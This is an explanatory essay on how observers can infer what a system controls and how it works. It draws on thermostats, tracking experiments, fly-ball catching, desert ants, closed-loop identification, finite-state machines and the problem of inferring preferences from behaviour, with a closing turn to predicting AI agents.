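A car on a tow rope would pass the first four steps, since it would stay behind her at every turn. It would fail the sixth because it would also stay there in fog. The sixth step also helps distinguish the variable a system controls from others that stay steady as a side effect. A thermostat keeps the air temperature steady at its sensor, which also steadies the temperature of a nearby bookshelf. Insulating the sensor from the room would end the control of both temperatures, while insulating the bookshelf wouldn't affect the heating.

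A disturbance can also distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. In one of Marken's experiments, participants moved a cursor to an upper mark when it turned blue and to a lower mark when it turned yellow. A model in which the colour triggered a hand movement accounted for 91% of the variance in the mouse's position, as did a model that controlled the cursor's position. When Marken had the computer push the cursor about, the first model's figure fell to 47% and the second's to 87%. The first model was bound to do worse because it did not include the cursor's position, but the result still shows that people were controlling where the cursor went rather than making a fixed hand movement for each colour.

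Marken also wrote a program that carries out the test on its user. Three figures move on a screen, each driven by the same mouse plus its own disturbance. The user chooses one and steers it along any path. The program correlates each figure's position with that figure's disturbance over the last 200 readings, and identifies the figure with clearly the lowest correlation as the one the user is controlling.

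Six people tried to do the same by watching while Marken steered. Each did 20 trials. Four did no better than guessing, which would be right one time in three, and the other two were right about 65% of the time. The program had an unfair advantage because it knew the disturbances, and Marken gives no figure for its accuracy in this experiment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that watching is unreliable than that the test is reliable.

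### Measuring the control

Step 4 needs a way to decide whether a change is "much smaller" than predicted. Powers compared the variance of the suspected variable with the variance it would have if the output and the disturbance were independent. When two independent influences add up, so do their variances. For *p* = *o* + *d*, this gives:

stability = (variance of *o* + variance of *d*) / variance of *p*

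If the output and the disturbance were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, the variance of *p* would be 2 and its standard deviation 1.41. In Kennaway's simulated controller, both had a standard deviation of about 1, but the standard deviation of the controlled variable was only about 0.043, roughly 33 times smaller than expected. The stability, as a ratio of variances, was therefore about 1,080. A stability near 1 shows no sign of control, and a value below 1 means that the output tends to add to the disturbance.

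Calculating stability requires some knowledge of the environment, specifically the feedback function, which describes how the system's output affects the variable. If each unit of output moves the variable by two units instead of one, the output contributes four times as much to the expected variance. A researcher who gets the feedback function wrong will therefore miscalculate the stability.

Marken's web page *Nature of Control* (2014) uses a slightly different baseline, the amount the variable would have varied if the person had done nothing. This would make the expected standard deviation in Kennaway's example 1 instead of 1.41. The difference hardly matters when control is good. But if a system moves independently of the disturbance, only the independence baseline gives a stability of 1.

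Neither version requires the researcher to know the reference value. On Marken's page, a user normally keeps a cursor under a target. If she keeps it an inch to the right instead, her average distance from the target is large, which looks like poor control, but the stability is still high.

Short records can mislead, because a disturbance and an unrelated output may cancel by chance for a while. Powers used a scale on which 0 meant no control and negative values meant the system was stabilising the variable. In his short runs, bars that nobody was controlling scored anywhere from −1 to +1. In ten-minute runs they scored close to 0, while controlled bars typically scored between −4 and −9.

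### Catching a fly ball

Researchers have compared several variables that a baseball fielder might control while running to catch a high ball. They generally agree that the fielder controls some feature of the ball's image, but disagree about which one.

One candidate comes from the geometry of the flight. Suppose the ball is going to land exactly where the fielder is standing. Let *T* be the total flight time, *v* the ball's horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Without air resistance, the ball's height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the fielder is *v*(*T* − *t*). If *α* is the angle above the horizontal at which she sees the ball, then:

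tan *α* = height / distance = *gt* / 2*v*

So tan *α* rises at a constant rate. If the ball is going to pass over her head, tan *α* rises faster and faster, and if it is going to fall short, the rise slows down. She could reach the right place by running so that tan *α* keeps rising at a constant rate. This proposal is called *optical acceleration cancellation*.

A second proposal, the *linear optical trajectory*, is that she runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line, with its vertical and sideways movements in a constant ratio. Marken instead proposes that she controls the vertical speed of the image, measured by the angle *α* itself, and how far the image is to the left or right of straight ahead. As Mansell and Carey point out, his model catches balls without using an internal model of physics or predicting the ball's path.

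In 2002, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings of fielders running for balls they could not catch. According to Marken, Shaffer and McBeath found that the image's path stayed straight for longer than its acceleration stayed constant, and concluded that fielders control straightness. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted the data, found that tan *α* accelerated when the ball was going over the fielder's head, and concluded that fielders use this acceleration.

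Marken then ran his own model on uncatchable balls. Its image paths were nearly straight and tan *α* accelerated, although the model controlled neither straightness nor acceleration. The recordings could not show which variable fielders control, because what a fielder sees depends on her running as well as on the ball.

Marken then used the model to show how the test would work. A simulated force pushed the ball from side to side in flight. The correlation between this disturbance and the sideways part of the image's path was 0.98, so the model was doing nothing to keep the path straight. The correlation between the disturbance and the image's displacement from straight ahead was −0.01, so the model was controlling that displacement. Both answers were correct, but Marken already knew them because he had built the model. He also made the pushes much larger than any a real ball would undergo.

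Frisbees provided a real disturbance because they swerve in flight. In 2004, Shaffer, McBeath and two colleagues recorded dogs catching them, and the image paths were clearly not straight. This counts against the simple version of the straight-line proposal, at least for dogs. The researchers suggested that the path consisted of two straight segments, or three in one case. Marken replied that three segments would also fit the paths produced by his model, which does not control straightness. If researchers can add a segment whenever the path bends, the proposal becomes very hard to refute.

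Separating acceleration from speed is harder, because almost anything that disturbs one disturbs the other. Shaffer, Marken and two other researchers had people chase toy helicopters that flew in highly irregular paths, and compared the people's movements with two simulations. The simulation that controlled optical speed accounted for 93% of the variance in the movements, and the one that controlled optical acceleration accounted for 75%.

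As with Powers's tracking models, the difference between the two fits is better evidence than the 93% itself. The difference favours Marken's proposal, but he is a party to the dispute and calls for more tests with different disturbances. People may also rely on a different variable when they chase a toy helicopter, because it does not follow the smooth arc that makes the acceleration of tan *α* useful for catching a ball. Marken suggests using virtual reality to disturb one candidate variable at a time, and testing each fielder separately because different people may control different variables.

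### Joint angles that compensate for each other

Movement scientists have a related method that needs no deliberate disturbance, because people never repeat a movement exactly. Many combinations of joint angles put a hand in the same place, and the set of all combinations that give the same result is called the *uncontrolled manifold*. If a person controls the result, she has to correct variations that change it but can ignore variations within the manifold. Her joint angles should therefore vary more within the manifold than in directions that lead out of it.

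Suppose someone rests her upper arm on a table and points a laser at a target on a distant wall, bending only her elbow and wrist. The laser's direction depends on the sum of the two angles. If the elbow angle is two degrees too large and the wrist angle two degrees too small, the laser still points at the target. On a graph of elbow angle against wrist angle, the manifold is the line on which the sum is constant.

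Suppose that over many attempts each angle has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the laser's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees. The two angles have a total variance of 8 square degrees. The part that changes the laser's direction, measured at right angles to the line, is 0.125, and the part along the line is 7.875, or 63 times as much. The stability measure leads to a similar conclusion. The direction would have a variance of 8 if the angles were independent, but its observed variance is 0.25, so the stability is 32.

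A researcher can repeat the calculation for other candidate variables, each with its own manifold. John Scholz and Gregor Schöner did this in 1999, when they introduced the method with a study of people standing up from a chair. People's joint angles varied in ways that kept the body's centre of mass steady but did less to keep the height of the head steady.

The result depends partly on how the researcher describes the posture. With the upper arm fixed, he could just as well record the directions of the forearm and the hand relative to the room. In the laser example, the variances of these directions would be 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16 instead of 63, and the two would be almost uncorrelated. The same movements would look like a steady hand on a less steady forearm, with no obvious compensation between joints.

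Unequal variability can also have a mechanical cause. If the hand were resting in a groove, the elbow and wrist would have to vary together whatever the person was trying to do. A researcher could get better evidence by gently pushing the forearm while the hand was free and seeing whether the wrist compensated.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

An object that is nailed down also resists disturbances and can be very stable. A nail or a stiff spring pushes back when disturbed, so finding an opposing force is not enough to show that a system controls a variable. The spring's force grows in proportion to its displacement from its resting point, just as a thermostat's output grows with the error.

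Kennaway points out that a ball in a bowl stays slightly off-centre under a steady push. The simpler thermostat also leaves a small error, so an offset does not rule out control. A source of energy, which Kennaway requires of a control system, is a better guide, as is a sensor. Covering a thermostat's sensor changes what the boiler does, whereas a spring has no sensor.

When variables move together, a researcher can make a different kind of mistake, correctly finding a control system but naming the wrong variable. Marken studied a task in which people kept a cursor level with a target that moved up and down some distance to the cursor's side. They might have been controlling the vertical gap between the two, or the angle of the line joining them. The target's movements disturbed both, and any hand movement that corrected one also corrected the other.

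Marken therefore varied the horizontal separation from 0 to 980 pixels, which changes the angle produced by a given gap but not the gap itself. Participants could not cancel this change, so he compared their tracking with simulations. The participants tracked worse at larger separations. A model that controlled the angle reproduced this decline almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99), while one that controlled the gap did not (0.51).

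The gap model could also match the decline if Marken made its perception less precise at each larger separation, which took four extra settings. The angle model needed one extra setting, for random noise, to match how well people tracked overall, and it came closer to their detailed movements. This favours the angle as the controlled variable, but only two people took part, apparently Marken himself and the colleague who wrote the tracking program.

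Disturbances that are too strong or too fast can make a controlled variable look uncontrolled. If a ball flies far over a fielder's head, every feature of its image will change, including the one she is trying to keep steady. Marken therefore recommends disturbances that the system can resist. The researcher may not know in advance which those are, so it makes sense to begin with small, slow ones.

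A system can also change its reference value during the test. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the reference value varied as much as the disturbance did, and independently of it. The controlled variable followed the reference value almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. The output had to both track the reference value and cancel the disturbance, so the output's variance was about 2. Adding the disturbance's variance of 1 gave an expected variance of 3 for the controlled variable, while its observed variance was about 1. The stability was therefore only about 3, although the control was excellent.

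The controlled variable's correlation with the disturbance was still indistinguishable from zero, at −0.031. Marken's program can therefore identify a figure that its user is steering along a changing path. A low correlation is evidence of control only if the disturbance would otherwise have moved the variable, because a variable that the disturbance cannot affect is also uncorrelated with it.

Some systems control a variable only part of the time or in one direction. A heating thermostat set to 20 degrees does nothing about a room at 26, so a researcher who tested it with an electric heater in July would conclude that it did not control temperature. Marken gives the example of someone who does not react when an acquaintance becomes distant. That person may still be controlling how close the two of them are, but want very little closeness. If the acquaintance became unusually friendly instead,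 the person might back away.

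## When do side effects reveal the mechanism?

Once a researcher knows which variable a system controls, much of its behaviour is no longer useful evidence about its mechanism. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees will run the heating harder on a cold night, whatever its mechanism. The useful evidence comes from behaviour that the goal and the weather don't determine.

### Comparing two explanations

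Suppose someone wants to know whether a neighbour's house has a gas boiler or electric heaters, and has no reason to favour either. He learns that the house stays at 20 degrees through a frost, but both systems would do that. Then, on a cold morning, he notices a white plume coming from the wall. Say 90% of houses with gas boilers produce such a plume, and so do 3% of electrically heated houses, because a tumble dryer can make one too. The plume is 30 times as likely with a boiler, so the odds in favour of a boiler rise from even to 30 to 1.

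The general rule compares two mechanisms, A and B:

likelihood ratio = P(side effect | A, goal, environment) / P(side effect | B, goal, environment)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". To update the odds, we multiply them by this ratio. If one in eleven nearby houses burned gas, the odds would start at 1 to 10 and the plume would raise them to 3 to 1.

If every successful system would produce a side effect, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking the side effect is. In the rubber-band demonstration, anyone or anything that kept the knot over the dot would have drawn the kangaroos, as the researchers' computer model did, so the kangaroos are no evidence about how the volunteer kept it there.

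Both probabilities have to assume the same goal and environment. A house that burns a lot of gas may have an inefficient boiler, or it may have an owner who likes the room at 23 degrees. If the neighbour knows the dial setting and the weather, he can work out how much heat the house needs. Only the difference between that and the gas burned is evidence about the boiler.

Repeated observations can also provide less evidence than they seem to. Seeing a plume on ten mornings does not multiply the odds by 30 ten times, because a dryer that runs at seven every morning would produce a plume on all ten.

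### The error that remains

In a thermostat, this subtraction is simple algebra. With the reference value at 0, the output worked out earlier splits into two terms:

*o* = −*kd*/(1 + *k*) = −*d* + *d*/(1 + *k*)

The first term, −*d*, is the output that perfect control would require in this environment. The second term is the leftover error, which equals the controlled variable *p*, and only this term depends on *k*. For a disturbance of 10 degrees, the error is 0.32 degrees at a gain of 30 and 0.16 at a gain of 60. The output changes by the same 0.16 degrees, because *p* = *o* + *d*, but this is a small part of nearly 10 degrees. The error is also better evidence because an observer can predict it without knowing the disturbance exactly. At a gain of 30, a one-degree mistake about *d* makes the predicted output wrong by almost a degree, but the predicted error wrong by only about a thirtieth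 of a degree.

The precision of the instruments also matters. Suppose the observer knows *d* and has a thermometer with a typical error of 0.05 degrees and a heat meter with a typical error equivalent to half a degree, both normally distributed. If both readings exactly match the values expected with a gain of 30, the thermometer reading is about 150 times as probable with a gain of 30 as with a gain of 60, while the heat meter reading is only about 1.05 times as probable.

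The observer also has to know the reference value, because a 0.16-degree error in the dial could make one gain look like the other. Comparing two days removes this requirement. Between the mild day and the frost in the first thermostat example, the output rose by 6 and the room temperature fell by 0.2. If nobody touched the dial, *k* must be 6/0.2, or 30, whatever the dial's setting.

The leftover error can distinguish between kinds of controller. Kennaway's controller keeps raising its output until the error is gone, so an error that persists under a steady disturbance is strong evidence against that design, unless the output has reached its limit.

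### When two heaters share the work

Suppose a room has two heaters, and each responds to the same error with its own gain:

*o*₁ = *k*₁(*r* − *p*)

*o*₂ = *k*₂(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *o*₁ + *o*₂ + *d*

The room temperature depends only on the sum of the gains. If *k*₁ + *k*₂ is 30, the heaters together add 15 degrees on the mild day and keep the room at 19.5, just as the single boiler did. Good control fixes this total almost completely, but it does not fix how the heaters divide it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives:

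*o*₁/*o*₂ = *k*₁/*k*₂

With gains of 20 and 10, the heaters add 10 and 5 degrees. With gains of 15 each, they add 7.5 degrees each. In the frost, the total rises to 21 degrees, and the first pair adds 14 and 7. The total changes with the weather while the two-to-one ratio stays the same, so an observer can infer the heaters' relative gains from the ratio but not from the total.

*Vector representation of control and of side-effects in the Outer World* draws the effects of an output as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each feature of the environment. The part of the arrow along the controlled variable opposes the disturbance, and the part at right angles to that variable is the side effect. We can draw the two heaters in a similar way. The sum of their outputs lies along the controlled variable, while the difference lies at right angles to it and makes one side of the room warmer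 than the other.

The split doesn't fully identify the mechanism. A single controller that sends two-thirds of the heat to one radiator would give the same two-to-one ratio. Fuel prices could also determine the split if the owner wants low bills as well as heat and one heater runs on cheaper fuel. An observer could check by seeing whether the split changes when the prices do.

Standing balance poses a similar problem, because two legs, each with an ankle and a hip, share the work of keeping the body upright. Two people could sway equally little while one of them relied much more on the left leg. Boonstra, Schouten and van der Kooij (2013), in *Identification of the contribution of the ankle and hip joints*, present a method for estimating how much each leg contributes in an individual person. They tested it on simulations of a body with two hinged segments, where the right answer was known.

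### Delays and limits

Many different mechanisms can bring a system to the same final response by different paths. Powers showed this, though he didn't emphasize it, in the version of his analysis where the output moves only a fraction of the way to its new value at each step. The table shows the output of a system with a gain of 30 after a disturbance of 1, for three values of that fraction.

| Step | Fraction 1/62 | Fraction 1/31 | Fraction 1.5/31 |
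|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.97 | −1.45 |
| 2 | −0.73 | −0.97 | −0.73 |
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.97 | −1.09 |
| Settled | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

The first system approaches its final value gradually, the second reaches it at once, and the third overshoots and swings back. An observer who saw the systems only after they had settled could not tell them apart, and one who saw only step 2 could not tell the first from the third. Someone who recorded the first few steps could easily distinguish all three.

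Timing can also reveal what a system senses. A plain thermostat cannot respond to a frost until the room starts to cool. If the boiler starts working harder an hour before that, the system probably has an outdoor sensor, a weather forecast or a timer. The early start is strong evidence against a plain thermostat, but it does not show which of the alternatives is correct.

A system that reaches its limit gives the same kind of evidence as Simon's overloaded bridge. Suppose one boiler can add at most 22 degrees to the room and another can add 30. They behave identically on the mild day and in the frost. On a night when the unheated room would be at −5, the smaller boiler runs at full power and the room reaches only 17 degrees, while the larger one keeps it at 19.2. The room temperature therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two boilers on most nights, and a very large one on the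 few nights cold enough to push the smaller boiler to its limit.

### Ants on stilts and stumps

Instead of waiting for a system to reach its limits, a researcher can change one part of it and see what mistakes follow. Saharan desert ants wander more than 100 metres looking for food and then walk straight home. They take their direction from the sky, but for a long time biologists did not know how they measured distance. Watching an ant get home safely doesn't show which method it used, because any method that worked would get it there.

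In an experiment published in 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zurich trained ants in Tunisia to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts and shortened others' by cutting them off halfway along the tibia. They gave each ant some food, and it started for home in a longer channel parallel to the first. When an ant has gone as far as it thinks the nest should be, it turns round and begins to search back and forth. The biologists used the middle of its first six turning points as its estimate of the distance.

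Ants with normal legs searched at a median of 10.20 metres, ants on stilts at 15.30 and ants on stumps at 5.75, with 25 ants in each group. These results fit the idea that ants measure distance by their steps. The ants had all walked out on normal legs, so the same number of steps would take them too far on stilts and not far enough on stumps.

The operation itself might have confused or weakened the ants, so the biologists put them back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants had the same step length on the way out and the way back. The ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25, so they could still find the right distance.

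The second test does not rule out that ants measure the time they spend walking, but their walking speeds help to test this. Normal ants walked home at 0.31 metres a second, ants on stilts at 0.29 and ants on stumps at 0.14. The table compares two sets of predicted distances. The first assumes that ants time their walk, and is based on these speeds. The second assumes that they count steps, and is based on high-speed films of other ants, which the biologists published in 2007.

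| | Stilts | Stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by a timer | 9.5 m | 4.6 m |
| Predicted by counting steps | 13.4 m | 7.4 m |
| Observed | 15.3 m | 5.75 m |

The result for the stumps hardly distinguishes the two explanations, and is slightly closer to the timer's prediction. The evidence against the timer comes from the ants on stilts, because a timer would have made them stop a little short and they went five metres too far.

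Vision is harder to rule out as an explanation. An ant's eyes are further from the ground when it is on stilts, so the ground seems to pass more slowly. If the ant measured distance by this apparent movement, it would also walk too far, and an ant on stumps would stop too soon. Both explanations therefore predict errors in the same direction. The biologists had tried to remove visual cues by painting the channel walls grey and covering the floor with sand too fine for the ants to see the grains. Earlier experiments had also shown that these ants can judge distance in complete darkness, and that moving patterns beneath them have only a small effect on their estimates.

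Step counting doesn't predict the errors exactly either. Based on the films, ants on stilts should have gone 31.5% too far, but they went 50% too far. The ants on stumps also made a larger error than predicted. The biologists suggested that vision might contribute slightly but left the matter open. The experiment is strong evidence that the ants' distance measurement depends on leg movements, but weaker evidence for any exact account of how.

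According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the ants do more than count their strides; they also take account of stride length, which varies with speed and load. Stilts would not have fooled an ant that correctly sensed the length of each stride. The ants may instead rely on something that normally varies with stride length, such as how their leg joints move, which the stilts could leave unchanged. Steck, Wittlinger and Wolf (2009) later disrupted the ants' normal gait by removing some of the legs that move together, to learn more about what the ants register.

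### Identification under feedback

Engineers often have to work out how a machine responds to its controls while a controller is operating it. They call this *closed-loop identification*. Disconnecting the controller would make the problem easier, but it might crash a drone or stop a factory.

In a simple version, the two equations are:

*y* = *Gu* + *v*

*u* = *r* − *Ky*

Here *y* is the controlled variable and *u* is the action that affects it. Engineers call *u* the input and *y* the output because they take the machine's side of the loop. *G* is the effect of each unit of action, and *v* is the disturbance, which engineers usually call noise. *K* is how strongly the controller reacts, and *r* is a signal from outside the loop. In the thermostat, moving the dial by one degree changes *r* by *K* units.

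The engineer wants to know *G*, and the obvious method is to record *u* and *y* and calculate the slope of *y* against *u*. To see what this gives, we can solve the two equations:

*y* = (*Gr* + *v*)/(1 + *GK*)

*u* = (*r* − *Kv*)/(1 + *GK*)

If *r* and *v* are independent and have variances *R* and *V*, the slope from a long record is:

(*GR* − *KV*)/(*R* + *K*²*V*)

With no outside signal, *R* is 0 and the slope is −1/*K*. It has nothing to do with *G*. As *R* becomes very large compared with *V*, the slope approaches *G*. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives this result separately for each frequency of the signals. (The formula on his slide has a minus sign in the denominator, where his own equations require a plus.)

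The thermostat shows how misleading the slope can be. *G* is 1, so each unit of heat warms the room by one degree. But the slope between the mild day and the frost is −0.2/6, or −1/30, which would mean that each extra unit of heat cools the room by a thirtieth of a degree.

If someone moves the dial at random, the estimate improves. The next table assumes that *G* is 1, *K* is 30 and the disturbance has a standard deviation of one degree.

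| Standard deviation of the dial setting | Estimated effect of each unit of heat |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | −0.03 |
| 0.18 degrees | 0.00 |
| 1 degree | 0.48 |
| 3 degrees | 0.90 |
| 10 degrees | 0.99 |

A little movement of the dial can make matters look worse, because at 0.18 degrees the heating seems to have no effect at all.

This is closely related to Powers's behavioural illusion, in which an experimenter studying an animal finds the inverse of the environment's feedback function. Here, the engineer is trying to learn about the environment but finds the inverse of the controller. Both observers find a relation that comes from a different part of the loop from the one they are studying. Engineers had identified their version before Powers published his paper. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) noted in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that several others had already pointed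 it out.

If *r* is fixed, a psychologist can also use the formula to infer *K*, a property of the controller, from the slope. However, an animal's reference value may vary for reasons an observer can't see, and this variation acts as an unrecorded *r*. The slope then depends on both the controller and the environment.

### How an outside signal helps

An engineer who records *r* can estimate *G* without waiting for *r* to dominate. He divides how much *y* changes with *r* by how much *u* changes with *r*. Both equations have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves *G*. The disturbance is unrelated to *r*, so even a large one averages out over a long record.

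A known disturbance added to the controlled variable *y* can be used to find the controller *K*, the other half of the loop. Each unit of disturbance changes *y* by 1/(1 + *GK*) and the action *u* by −*K*/(1 + *GK*), so dividing the change in *u* by the change in *y* gives −*K*.

This provides a remedy for the behavioural illusion. An experimenter who compares the subject's action with the disturbance mostly measures the environment. Comparing the action with the small movement that the disturbance still causes in the controlled variable gives the system's own gain. In the earlier table of slopes, doubling the effect of each unit of output roughly halved the responses of both the output and the controlled variable, so dividing the output's response by the controlled variable's gives about 30 both times. When control is good, the experimenter is dividing by a very small number, so he needs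 precise measurements or a long record, especially if the subject's movements are a little random.

*Comparison of different methods to identify and quantify balance control* (2005) argues that many studies of human balance wrongly applied correlations and linear regression to recordings of people swaying, as though no feedback were present. It concludes that researchers have to disturb people's balance in known ways to separate the mechanics of the body from the mechanism that controls it. Pasma, van Kordelaar and colleagues did this by continuously rotating the surface on which 20 healthy young people stood and measuring how the rotation affected body sway, the turning force at the ankles and the activity of the lower leg muscles.

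Changing the controller can work as well as adding a signal. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, uses a system whose present value depends on its last value and the last action:

*y*(*t*) + *ay*(*t* − 1) = *bu*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

*u*(*t*) = −*fy*(*t*)

The random noise *e* is new at each moment. If we substitute for *u* in the first equation, the previous value of *y* is multiplied by *a* + *bf*. We can therefore estimate this sum from the record, but not *a* and *b* separately. Suppose *a* is −0.9, *b* is 0.5 and *f* is 1, so the sum is −0.4. The same record would fit a system where *a* is −0.4 and *b* is 0, meaning the controller's actions had no effect.

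Knowing *f* does not help, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out for a system of this form, but running the controller at a second setting does. If *f* becomes 0.6, the record gives *a* + 0.6*b* = −0.6. Together with *a* + *b* = −0.4, this has only one solution, the correct one. The information comes entirely from the difference between the two settings, and neither is better than the other.

Estimates can be accurate even when a system is under feedback. If the signal varies enough, engineers can fit a model that predicts each value of *y* from earlier values of *y* and *u*. Enqvist shows that this works under feedback if the model can also describe the noise correctly. In his example with 10,000 samples, the estimate was biased when the model's description of the noise was too simple, and accurate when the description was flexible enough. Gustavsson and colleagues add that feedback need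 not make estimates less accurate, and that the best experiment may include it.

But the record alone may not show whether the engineer has succeeded. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that infinitely many systems produce the same record when the controller is fixed, linear and noise-free, so the engineer has to know something beforehand about how complicated the real system is. More recent methods face the same basic difficulty. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) says the most notable challenge in learning a model from such data is the correlation that feedback creates between actions and noise.

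### Was Powers right about side effects?

When Powers wrote that side effects "tell us nothing about the principles of control", he meant effects that play no part in the loop's operation. The leftover error and delays in the controlled variable are part of that operation, so they are not counterexamples to his claim.

His claim holds for any side effect that depends only on total output, as long as the systems being compared all control the variable well. Suppose two houses have identical boilers but thermostats with gains of 30 and 60. The boilers make almost the same noise on any given night because they produce almost the same heat. Someone could record the noise all winter and learn a lot about the weather, but still not know which house had which thermostat.

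It also holds if "the principles of control" means the general fact that negative feedback cancels disturbances. We can work that out from the equations without hearing a boiler, and this narrow reading is enough for his criticism of Wiener's diagram.

The claim does not hold as a general rule about mechanisms. If two heaters warm a room, the warm patch on one side is a side effect by Powers's own definition, since the thermostat would work just as well without it. But the patch is evidence of how the heating is divided between the two heaters. Even the gas bill can help if the observer knows how much heat the house needed, because an inefficient boiler burns more gas for the same heat.

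The desert ants are a less obvious case. Suppose an ant walks until its running estimate of the distance home reaches zero. Its true distance from the nest is then a side effect, just as the aircraft's real attitude is for a pilot who controls only the instruments. With normal legs, the estimate matches the true distance, so the ant's arrival at the nest reveals little about how it made the estimate. On stilts, the ant can still bring its estimate to zero but end up five metres past the nest.

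## What can be proved about a system's insides from its behaviour alone?

The biologists who put ants on stilts had only a few mechanisms to compare and 25 ants in each group. An observer with more data might learn more, and several theorems address what he could infer from a complete and exact record of everything a system would do. Some show that even such a record leaves the mechanism or the goal open. Others show that a system with certain abilities must contain certain information about its surroundings. These two kinds of theorem can seem to contradict each other because they rest on quite different assumptions.

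### Lamps with one button

Suppose a lamp has a single button that turns it on and off. The mechanism inside could be a switch with two states, or a counter that cycles through four states, one per press, and lights the lamp in the second and fourth. Both lamps respond identically to any number of presses, so no experiment with the button can show which mechanism a lamp contains.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore analysed machines that have a limited number of internal states. Every input moves the machine to another state, and an observer sees only an output that depends on the state.

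A finite experiment may not even establish how such a machine will behave. Another lamp could contain a counter that makes it ignore the thousandth press. Someone who stopped after 999 presses would have the same record as if the lamp were ordinary. However long the experiment, a machine with enough states could behave like an ordinary one throughout and then do something different.

An upper limit on the number of states makes a finite test possible. If two machines with *m* and *n* states can be told apart at all, some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 2 inputs will do it. The states of both machines can be sorted into groups that give the same output now, then into smaller groups that also give the same outputs after one more input, and so on. Once an extra input fails to split any group, no later input will split one either. There are at least two groups at the start and never more groups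 than states, so the splitting must stop within *m* + *n* − 2 steps. For an ordinary two-state lamp and a sealed one with at most 1,000 states, the limit is 1,000 presses, exactly enough to catch the lamp that ignores the thousandth press.

This guarantee has limited practical use. With two buttons instead of one, comparing two ten-state machines could mean trying all 262,144 sequences of 18 presses, restarting both machines each time. A memory of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states. The limit on the number of states must also come from something other than the experiment, such as a look inside the case, though looking inside a neural network can still leave several possible explanations. Engineers who study a machine under feedback need similar prior knowledge. Even a successful experiment shows only what the machine will do, so it doesn't help distinguish the switch from the four-state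 counter.

### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

Inferring goals from behaviour raises a similar problem. One way to make an AI system do what people want is to have it infer their preferences from their behaviour, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The method usually assumes that people choose well, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if an observer assumes nothing about how rational a person is.

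They describe the person by two unknowns. The *reward function* *R* gives a score to each action in each situation, and the *planner* *p* turns those scores into behaviour. The result is a *policy* *π*, a rule for what the person does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's whole policy, *π*, and so can predict everything the person does. The observer must still divide the policy into a reward function and a planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function will fit, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces *π*.

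A man who loses at chess every evening may be a bad player who wants to win, a good player who wants to lose, or someone who cares about neither and moves the pieces out of habit.

The opposite explanation is especially hard to get rid of. For any planner *p*, define its negative, −*p*, as the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with the opposite one. Then:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

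A person who is good at getting what he likes behaves identically, in every situation, to a person who hates those same things and is equally good at getting them. Giving them more time to think would not help us tell them apart, because anything that made the planner *p* better at pursuing the reward *R* would make the opposite planner −*p* better at avoiding the opposite reward −*R*. Asking them would not help either, because their answers are part of their behaviour.

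When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. By this measure, −*p* and −*R* are about as simple as *p* and *R*, because the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

They also describe three implausible explanations that are simpler than the sensible one. In the first, the person has no preferences and just follows the policy. In the second, he is rewarded at each moment for doing exactly what the policy says, and he takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward. In the third, he is penalised for doing what the policy says, and he takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward. A short program can build any of these from the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than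 the policy itself, because applying the explanation's planner to its reward function is a short step that produces the policy. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, which makes it longer.

The lengths of the explanations depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present the result as semi-formal and restrict it to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But the choice should make little difference here, because a few extra instructions are negligible compared with a description of everything a person would ever do.

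Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result about *regret*, the value lost by not following the best policy. However a helper acts on a person's inferred preferences, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

The Test for the Controlled Variable works even when behaviour cannot show which combination of reward and planner a system has. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees could have a reward that is highest at 20 and a planner that maximises it, or a reward that is lowest at 20 and a planner that minimises it. The test identifies 20 degrees as the goal in both cases, because it defines the goal as the result that the system restores. The difference matters if a helper takes over the heating and tries to maximise the reward, because under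 the second description the helper would drive the room away from 20 degrees.

In practice, people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about each other that they did not get from observation alone, and they want to build such assumptions into AI systems. Narrower assumptions already help. Evans and colleagues, whom they cite, decided in advance which biases to consider, such as short-sighted planning, and then inferred people's preferences and biases together.

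### Predicting a medical AI in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume more about the system and ask an easier question, which is how it will behave in a new environment. They suppose that an AI has a *world model*, an internal representation of how the environment responds to its actions, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best average outcome. The observer can measure this outcome. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observer knows nothing else about the model.

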